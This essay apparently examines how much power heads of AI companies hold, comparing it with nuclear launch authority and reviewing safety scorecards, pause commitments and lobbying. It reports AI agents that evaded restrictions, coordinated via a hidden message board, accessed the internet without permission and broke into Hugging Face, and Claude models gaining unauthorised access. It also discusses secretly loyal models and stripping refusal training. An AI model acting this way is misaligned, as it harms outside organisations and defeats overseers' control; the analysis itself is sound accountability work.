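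In many versions of Bostrom's model, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. Researchers would learn most about safety during that pause, because they could then study the real system. If Amodei is right about how much today's models can teach researchers, the period when a delay is most useful may already have begun.

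### What the case for speed would ask of a leader

A leader who believes that delaying a technology will cause deaths must be able to show that speed saves lives. The head of an AI company who defends racing on the grounds that AI could help cure cancer should put a good deal of computing power into medicine, and should push for faster trials if trials are holding up a cure. A leader who puts most of the computing power into advertising or office software is using cancer patients as an excuse.

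The leader would not gain the public's consent by promising cures, either. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) argues that people fear losing their sense of purpose and control of their lives, which a cure would not restore. It compares AI to nuclear power, whose accidents and association with bombs made people hate it despite its benefits. Anyone who wants the benefits of AI soon therefore has reason to fear a large accident, which might delay those benefits for longer than a planned slowdown would. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) similarly argues that slower development would be smoother, and therefore faster in the end.

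The leader would also need an honest estimate of the risk, since the answer in the cancer example is different at a risk of one per cent than at ten. Trump has given no estimate and has only assured people that the bad things won't happen. The leader would have to be willing to stop, too. Bostrom points out that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge can and will let the results change their decisions, and it is hard to see how a president could do that while keeping a promise never to hold the technology back.

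## How much destructive power lies in how few hands

A US president could start a nuclear war within minutes, while a president's misjudgment of AI might take years to do great harm. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a few people being able to cause mass destruction, because outsiders know roughly how many weapons exist and, for the United States at least, who may order their use. They are therefore a useful baseline for judging how much power the heads of AI companies hold.

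### The nuclear baseline

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were available for use. Most of the rest were retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | Warheads available for use | Share | Who may order their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | 45 per cent | The president, perhaps only with two others |
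| United States | about 3,700 | 38 per cent | The president alone |
| China | about 620 | 6 per cent | The Central Military Commission, or perhaps its chairman alone |
| Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel | about 1,000 together | 11 per cent | Varies |

More than 2,100 of these warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, some American warheads have a yield of 475 kilotons or more. A 475-kiloton warhead has about thirty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

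Measured by nuclear weapons alone, today's leaders hold less destructive power than their predecessors did in the mid-1980s. The world had about 70,000 warheads then, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev each commanded far more than Trump or Putin does now. The difference matters less than it seems, because a few hundred warheads could destroy most of the large cities in any country. The number available for use is also rising again, and grew by about 130 in the year to January 2026.

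### How an American president orders a strike

The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons rests more on policy than on law. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper leaving the decision to the president. Dumbacher explains that President Truman wanted the decision in one person's hands to limit what his generals could do.

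President Kennedy was unsure how far his authority to order a strike went. In 1962, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Launch Authority* (2017), he asked his military advisers whether he could order an immediate strike on the Communist bloc without first consulting the secretary of defence or the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, and they told him he could.

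The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes what would happen if warning systems detected an attack:

1. The president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders. They assess the attack and explain the options.
2. The president decides whether to respond, and how. An aide who is always nearby carries a case known as the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. If there is time, the president can ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, for a different plan.
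3. The president proves his or her identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card known as the "biscuit".
4. The president sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which prepares the weapons and launches them.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts therefore think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. But the president would not have to decide that quickly, because enough American weapons would survive an attack to retaliate later.

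A president can also order a nuclear first strike under the same authority. With no incoming missile, the president could take days to decide and consult anyone, but is not required to. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command.

Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. According to The Cipher Brief, they would have to consider whether the president had the authority to give the order, whether it would break a statute or an international obligation, and whether the strike would satisfy the laws of war. Those laws require that an attack be militarily necessary, distinguish soldiers from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

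Military officers' duty to refuse illegal orders protects the world better from an obviously mad order than from a bad one that is harder to recognize. If a president ordered the destruction of a foreign capital because its leader had insulted him, any senior officer should see that the order was illegal. But if the president ordered a strike on missile silos during a crisis because of a mistaken intelligence report, the order might look lawful.

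General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, expected doubts about an order's legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. When a senator asked him in November 2017 what would happen if he told the president he was not ready to proceed, Kehler said he didn't know.

### Russia and China

Much less is known about the other two large nuclear powers. According to the state news agency TASS (2020), Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, as did the version Putin approved in 2024. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reports that the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have access to the codes. The system is meant to stop one person from launching alone, though it is unclear whether all three have to take part. Either way, the two officials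 are a weak check on the president because he can dismiss them.

In China, a 2004 military text suggests that the authority belongs to the Central Military Commission or to its chairman, Xi Jinping. The commission once had eleven members. After Xi removed several generals, the last in January 2026, only one member was left besides him, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*. It therefore makes little difference now whether the commission or its chairman decides.

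China keeps most of its warheads away from their launchers. A sudden order from Xi would therefore need more time and more people than one from Trump, which gives someone a chance to object. According to War on the Rocks, almost all nuclear states say that at least two people must act together to use a weapon. In the United States, that rule stops a rogue officer from acting alone but gives no one a say in the president's decision.

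### Who controls the AI companies

No head of an AI company has anything like the US president's nuclear football. To see how few people control frontier AI, we have to look at who can choose each company's directors, since the directors can replace the chief executive. The details below come from the companies' filings and announcements, though later share sales will have changed some of the percentages.

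| Company | Who has the final say | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half the votes between them at the end of 2024 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61 per cent of the votes in 2025 |
| SpaceX, which owns the former xAI | Elon Musk | Nearly 80 per cent of the votes before the two companies merged |
| OpenAI | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Power to appoint and remove the company's directors, under the restructuring of October 2025 |
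| Anthropic | The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Power to appoint a majority of the directors, under rules published in 2023 |

Page, Brin and Zuckerberg have this control because their special shares carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of Meta, but the other shareholders cannot outvote him even if they all agree. He and Musk also run their companies, so each can make a decision and prevent anyone from reversing it. Page and Brin let Sundar Pichai run Google and Hassabis run its AI laboratory.

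OpenAI and Anthropic tried to avoid this kind of personal control. The members of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including Altman, choose their own successors. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement.

About twenty people have the final say over five of the most important AI companies, counting four founders, fewer than a dozen OpenAI directors and a handful of trustees. That is not many more than the number of people who can order a nuclear strike. In practice, the chief executives and their closest colleagues decide what to train and when to release it. The directors and trustees could overrule them, but might never do so.

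### Who has the computing power

Training a model also takes chips and electricity, which are in different hands. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors.

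These shares count computing power by who owns it, which can differ from who uses it. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft, among others. A data centre in Amazon's total might therefore be training Anthropic's next model, and Anthropic's leaders, rather than Amazon's, would decide what that model learns and whether it is safe to release.

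Amazon's share still gives it power, because it could refuse to renew a contract. TSMC could do far more, since almost every frontier company depends on its factories, and a long stoppage there would slow the whole field. But TSMC has no model it could use to attack anyone. Companies at the bottom of the supply chain have a good deal of power to stop AI development but very little influence over its direction.

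### The power to destroy

A president who orders a nuclear strike can be fairly sure it will kill a great many people. The head of an AI company who wanted to kill a million people would need a model capable of planning the attack, staff who did not notice or did not object, and some way to act in the physical world. No one has shown that any company head could do this today.

Destructive potential also includes harm that leaders do not intend, and there the comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring. An AI company could cause a disaster while everyone in charge was trying to prevent one. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face although nobody at the company told them to. A nuclear weapon is very unlikely to explode without a deliberate order, partly because American weapons have had special locks since the 1960s.

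It also matters how large a disaster we mean. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence. People live in many places and can adapt, so evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not evidence that it could kill everyone. Anyone who claims that it could has to explain why the survivors would fail to recover. The same applies to nuclear war, which would kill enormous numbers of people but might leave many alive.

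A few heads of state plainly hold great destructive power. The heads of AI companies do too, if the critics are right about where the technology is going. They can already expose everyone to a risk, but critics and sceptics disagree about how large it is.

### The power to rule

The power to destroy a country does not enable a leader to govern it. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only state with atomic bombs, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe. Threats of annihilation are too crude for most political purposes, and a ruler needs millions of people to collect taxes, keep order and run the economy.

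Amodei has warned that AI could remove the need for many people's help. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. A leader with enough capable AI systems might need only a handful of people.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI might help a small group seize a state. The leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could keep the most useful capabilities to themselves. A secretly loyal model might, for example, seem to obey the army but actually serve the founder of the company that trained it. If the army used that model to run its drones, the founder could control them without any soldier's help.

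The world is still a long way from this. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, that mature democracies hardly ever have coups, and that no company earns as much as one per cent of the world's income. The leading AI companies also restrain one another. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in capability. She worries that a company might pull ahead if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, because a lead of a few months would then matter much more.

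### How likely such rule is

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted under the name nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Routes that go through company leaders alone account for about 8 per cent. The estimate, the best known of its kind, appeared on 26 November 2026 in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

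Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest risks are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. A company acting alone is less likely to succeed because its own government can see it becoming too powerful and can stop it.

Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. The figures are lower for anyone who doubts either assumption. If superintelligence has a 70 per cent chance of arriving this century, and researchers then have a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The overall figure then falls from 23 per cent to about 8 per cent, and the figure for companies from 8 per cent to about 3 per cent.

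The assumption about alignment also means that these estimates concern a different risk from the one that worries Hubinger. He fears that people will lose control of AI, whereas nonplus asks who will control it if people don't lose control. Progress on alignment would reduce the danger of extinction but make a dictator's AI more dependable.

The numbers are personal judgements. According to nonplus, the ranges are wide and combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can help a forecaster notice a missing step, but it adds no data. No group of fewer than 25 people has ever controlled humanity's future, so nobody can check how often such estimates come true.

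The reasoning about governments is more useful than the figure, because outsiders can test it. A government can stop a company only if it notices the danger and is able to act. Secret loyalties would make the danger harder to notice, and a government that relied on the company's models for its defence would find it harder to act. The Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* covers a report that warned of this dependence in July 2026. If the dependence deepens, the 8 per cent figure will look too low.

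### The power to prevent harm

Cotra compares defence against AI to policing, where the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already use AI to find and fix flaws in software before attackers can use AI to exploit them. The company with the best model can therefore decide who gets this protection first. It might offer early access to hospitals and power companies, or only to its largest customers.

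The power to prevent harm is less concentrated than the power to cause it, in the sense that no single leader has enough to prevent it alone. If Anthropic's directors thought a new kind of model was too dangerous to build, they could keep Anthropic from building it, but not OpenAI, Google or a Chinese company. An American president has the same difficulty with nuclear weapons, because giving up American ones would leave thousands of Russian ones.

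Because any one leader may thus be enough to cause a catastrophe, preventing it takes all of them. We can therefore fairly blame a leader for failing to control his or her own company, but less so for failing to make the world safe.

### When the power spreads

Some evidence suggests that AI is making destructive power less concentrated. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run these open-weight models, and the best of them are only months behind the best closed ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that one determined person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts.

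In *Possible Futures*, Borretti (2026) thinks such a person could probably already cause a catastrophe. A terrorist group might take an open model, remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and use it to develop a biological weapon. With a closed model, the group could break the project into innocent-looking questions. Borretti adds that a catastrophe could also be accidental. A government laboratory could use AI to run many more experiments on dangerous pathogens, and a pathogen might escape.

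A biological weapon requires more than knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but in 1993 it sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax over part of Tokyo and made no one seriously ill. Today's AI models might have helped it avoid that mistake, but it would still have had to obtain, grow and spread a lethal strain. Borretti's "probably" seems too confident for small groups, though less so for laboratories that already have the pathogens and the staff.

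If the ability to cause a catastrophe does spread, the risk could be greater than when only a few leaders have it. Suppose nine leaders can each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is about 0.9 per cent. Now suppose that 10,000 small groups can do it, and that each is a hundred times less likely to. The risk is then about 9.5 per cent, roughly ten times as high. Both figures assume that the actors behave independently, and come from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of actors and *p* is each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe.

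A would-be dictator is less likely to succeed if thousands of other people have equally good AI, because they can resist. Publishing a model's weights may therefore protect people from tyranny while exposing them to terrorists. Which of these matters more depends on what the model can do.

Leaders' decisions still matter when models are open-weight. The heads of a few companies choose whether to publish weights, and so whether the spread Bill Joy feared takes place. They cannot take the weights back afterwards. Because open-weight models lag by some months, the leading companies also have that long to warn people and repair the most serious flaws, if they choose to.

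The lag probably understates the leaders' advantage. It covers only models that the public can use, but companies also run stronger ones internally. Someone with a data centre that can run a million copies of a model is also more powerful than someone with the same model and a single rack of computers. The weights may spread while most of the computing power stays with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

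Power might also leave human hands altogether. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes. As AI takes over the work, decision-makers who keep people involved will lose out to those who don't. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* calls the possible result a "power shift", in which many actors still share power but none of them is human. Company heads would then lose control too, which would make the way they use their power now more important.

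### Data that would settle the question

We would learn the most about destructive power from experiments with non-experts. Researchers could ask two groups to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, one with help from the best open-weight model and the other with only an internet search. If the group with the open-weight model did much better, destructive ability would be spreading. If only people with a closed or internal model improved, it would be concentrated, at least until open models caught up. Companies would have to let outsiders test their internal models for this to work.

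To judge how few hands control computing power, we would need to know who owns it, how much of it each company uses, what share goes to training new models, and who can cut off access. The cloud companies have most of the information beyond ownership in their contracts.

The power to rule depends more on details inside each company. Outsiders would need to know how many people can start a large training run, whose approval they need, and whether anyone can change a model's training without leaving a record. Wide share ownership would matter little if three people at a company could secretly alter a model that an army uses. Evaluators with lasting access could learn these details if companies let them see the training systems as well as the finished models.

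Even the size of nuclear arsenals is getting harder to check. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Britain stopped publishing the size of its stockpile in 2021, and Kristensen and Korda say that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals.

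## What the companies have done

AI companies publish much more about their dangerous work than nuclear-armed states do. They describe how they test models, what would make them hold one back and sometimes what went wrong. Several groups have scored companies on these documents. The scores help to show whether leaders look for dangers and let others judge them. They show much less about whether leaders will accept a loss for the sake of safety, because the evidence for that is what a company did when it had something to lose.

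### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire, which five companies returned. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. These are the overall results for five American developers, with three of the six areas:

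| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F | F |

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy. Those three scored higher than the rest mainly because they do more safety research.

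The grades warrant caution. The institute has campaigned for a pause, and the panel included Stuart Russell, who is well qualified to judge the companies but is also a critic of them. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by two hundredths of a point and is still listed with that grade in one passage of the institute's text.

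The institute also had to assume that the companies' reports were true. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment on evidence that ended on 3 June, by which time OpenAI's agents had started getting around their restrictions. But it had noticed that OpenAI's outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company, and it advised OpenAI to assess internal risks before such use. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July.

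### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them a year later. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect the models' weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Meta 67. The average across all 16 companies was 53. Companies did worst on protecting weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

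Two members of the team scored every question separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time. Random guessing would produce about 50 per cent agreement on questions where about half the answers are yes, so 76 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues mostly blame the disagreements on the vague wording of promises such as "advance privacy".

Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they did not generate any. But a company that guards its model weights well and does not disclose how would score zero. The study also could not show whether the promises changed what companies did.

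Companies made stronger promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and set limits on acceptable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it within those limits. Sixteen companies signed at first. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* covers a watchdog's finding that ten of them, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly done everything they had promised. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework.

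*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores. Many companies hedge on the commitments that would constrain them most. For example, they write that they "may consider" pausing, without making clear who would decide.

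Anthropic's scores of 80 per cent and 34 per cent are compatible because Wang and colleagues gave credit for meeting a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues asked for the kind of assurance expected of a nuclear plant. Neither team could see what happened inside the company. The studies are also not fully independent of the Index, because the Future of Life Institute used criteria and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their work.

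*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that companies write their own commitments, decide whether they have kept them and revise them alone, without having to justify their decisions to any forum. This objection is close to Bovens's distinction between openness and accountability. It is no longer entirely true of California, which can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

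### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safety measures for more dangerous models. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. This commitment applied regardless of what anyone else did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

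In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment. TIME magazine reported that under the new policy the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The Future of Life Institute describes the change as a retreat from a unilateral pause to the "consideration" of one, depending on competitors.

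Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated to TIME the company's argument that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little. The company also argued that tests often cannot show clearly whether a model has become too dangerous, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy does add outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the Index still rated Anthropic's framework the best of the nine.

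Kaplan may be right about what a pause by one company would achieve, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise and was praised for it. By 2026 its models were much closer to the point where keeping the promise might be expensive. Anthropic openly announced and explained the change, which is better than quietly rewriting a safety test two weeks before a rival's launch. But the old promise would have let outsiders see whether the company would accept a serious loss, which they may now never learn.

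OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. If every company may relax its rules once a rival has done so, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell says that companies now plan to release models even if doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". That overstates the policies. They allow such releases, which is bad in itself, but they contain no plan to make them.

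### When OpenAI noticed that its agents had escaped

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe what staff knew at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents using the internet without permission | Did not stop the work |
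| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' improvised message board | Decided the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The agents' activity had crashed an internal service, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board | Rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents, without knowing whose they were | Contacted Hugging Face, not suspecting its own agents |
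| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to link the agents to the attack | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, after OpenAI had restarted the tests. By then, different staff had twice noticed the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know it existed. Much the same thing had gone wrong at Boeing with the 2012 simulator test.

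Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* repeats a Wall Street Journal report about OpenAI's delay in disclosing an attack by its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) suggests that OpenAI was unaware of the attack rather than covering it up. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys, and it realised that its agents were the attackers only after Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. This is still alarming, because OpenAI was deliberately testing how well its agents could hack.

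OpenAI was slow to explain what had happened. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed report and OpenAI only seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI released a full technical report on 26 August, the same day that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

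In its unusually frank August account, OpenAI writes that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signs should have led to a quicker response. It had not switched on its monitoring of models' written reasoning for these tests, and it estimates that the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. On this evidence, OpenAI's leaders look negligent rather than reckless, because they had a way to detect the problem and did not make sure that anyone used it.

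Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed this problem, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta disclosed that its models had done something similar. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and publishing what it found, but it seems to have looked only because of what happened to a rival.

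### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It also moved staff to safety work, put its largest planned training run on hold and postponed the release of its next model, Astra, which came out on 3 September. It told staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says these steps caused significant costs and delays.

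Later that month, another research model gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a written argument that a model is safe, and a review both before the model moves from research to staff use and before release.

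The September incident shows that the August repairs were not good enough, but OpenAI's response had improved a great deal. In May, it had not interrupted any work over unauthorised internet access, while in September it stopped its most important work for eleven days. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it, and OpenAI has now used its own.

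Self-interest explains part of this. In July the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read hundreds of its stored secrets, so even a company indifferent to everyone else would have stopped to make repairs. Holding back the largest training run until there was more evidence of alignment seems to go beyond self-interest.

### What the companies ask of lawmakers

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already in Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require people who evaluate models to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

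Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only if it could show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. This falls short of the aircraft-style rules that Amodei had asked for in June, because an aircraft maker has to satisfy the regulator before the plane carries passengers. Under the bill, the government might not be able to prove the danger until it was too late. In early July, nobody could have shown a judge that OpenAI's agents were about to attack another company, because OpenAI's own leaders did not know it.

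In fairness to Anthropic, even a weak federal law would bind companies more than promises do, and the Index's reviewers thought the company's dealings with lawmakers were generally positive. They were more critical of OpenAI, which opposed California's law on safety frameworks and changed its position on an Illinois bill within a month. In September, New York legislator Alex Bores said publicly that OpenAI had also tried to weaken or defeat plans for compulsory outside audits in several states, Axios reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that began with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the group's purpose as discouraging politicians from regulating AI.

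OpenAI has also called for global institutions that could slow development, and has promised to let in embedded evaluators. Yet in September it still had no formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that he wanted one and called the lack of one "the big issue". OpenAI invites inspectors while one of its leaders pays to keep regulators away, so it has accepted only the kind of outside judgement it can choose.

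### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has a cleaner record than OpenAI, but that record is little evidence of how the company would behave under pressure. Google scored well on its promises to the White House and has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. But the Index's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release over its executives' objections, and they found no independent audit.

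They also saw a gap between Hassabis, who speaks seriously about the dangers, and Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". This may reflect his limited power more than insincerity, since he runs the laboratory but not the parent company or its lobbyists. He could at least say publicly where he disagrees with them.

Meta has improved since the previous edition. It has published a more detailed framework, and it pays outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But it has enforced an agreement that stops a critic from disparaging the company, which may discourage others from speaking up. The framework gives Meta's board no power over releases, so Zuckerberg makes the final decisions on safety.

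The gap between what a leader says and what his company does is widest at xAI, now part of SpaceX. Musk has warned about AI for years, supported a strict California safety bill in 2024, and endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. xAI's safety framework sets limits on some risks, but the company has no procedure that ties those limits to release decisions. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also cited reports that people had used the company's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale, the kind of present harm that O'Sullivan accuses leaders of ignoring. Musk holds a majority of the votes, so he cannot blame shareholders or the board for any of this.

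### Models that staff do not trust

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

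Axios did not count the employees, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the report fits what the companies say publicly. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe.

Anthropic is right about that, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An unreleased model can still escape, and its developers can use it to build the next one. Outsiders would also know less about how capable AI had become. A company that withholds a model from customers while its own researchers use it every day gives up revenue but keeps competing to build more capable AI. So a decision not to release a model is good evidence of caution about customers and the public, but weak evidence that the company is slowing down.

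### Costly restraint in the record

Costly restraint would mean giving up something valuable because of a danger to other people, when no government has required it and a rival might benefit. It would also have to last long enough to make a difference. A clear example would be a company that stopped its largest training run for six months while its competitors carried on, and lost customers as a result. No frontier company has done anything like that. There are some smaller cases:

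| Decision in 2026 | What the company gave up | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions | The contract | It has continued to seek military work |
| In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking, from general release | Wider sales, until it released a safer successor in June | Chosen partners could still use Mythos |
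| In August, OpenAI paused some training and postponed Astra | Time | It also had its own systems to repair |
| From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and testing its best models | Eleven days | Its earlier repairs had failed |

Other delays do not count, because the companies did not choose them. In June, for example, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked it to.

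The best evidence in favour of any leader is Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The company was worried about autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, and it refused even though it lost the contract and rivals were available to take its place. But in June an interviewer asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a strike on an Iranian school that reportedly killed about 120 children. He admitted that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but said the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. Amodei had given up a contract on principle without making sure he could find out how the military used Claude.

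Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have shown less progress. The Index credits the first two with better frameworks, research and rewards for finding flaws, but not with abandoning or postponing a model. It lists no progress for xAI.

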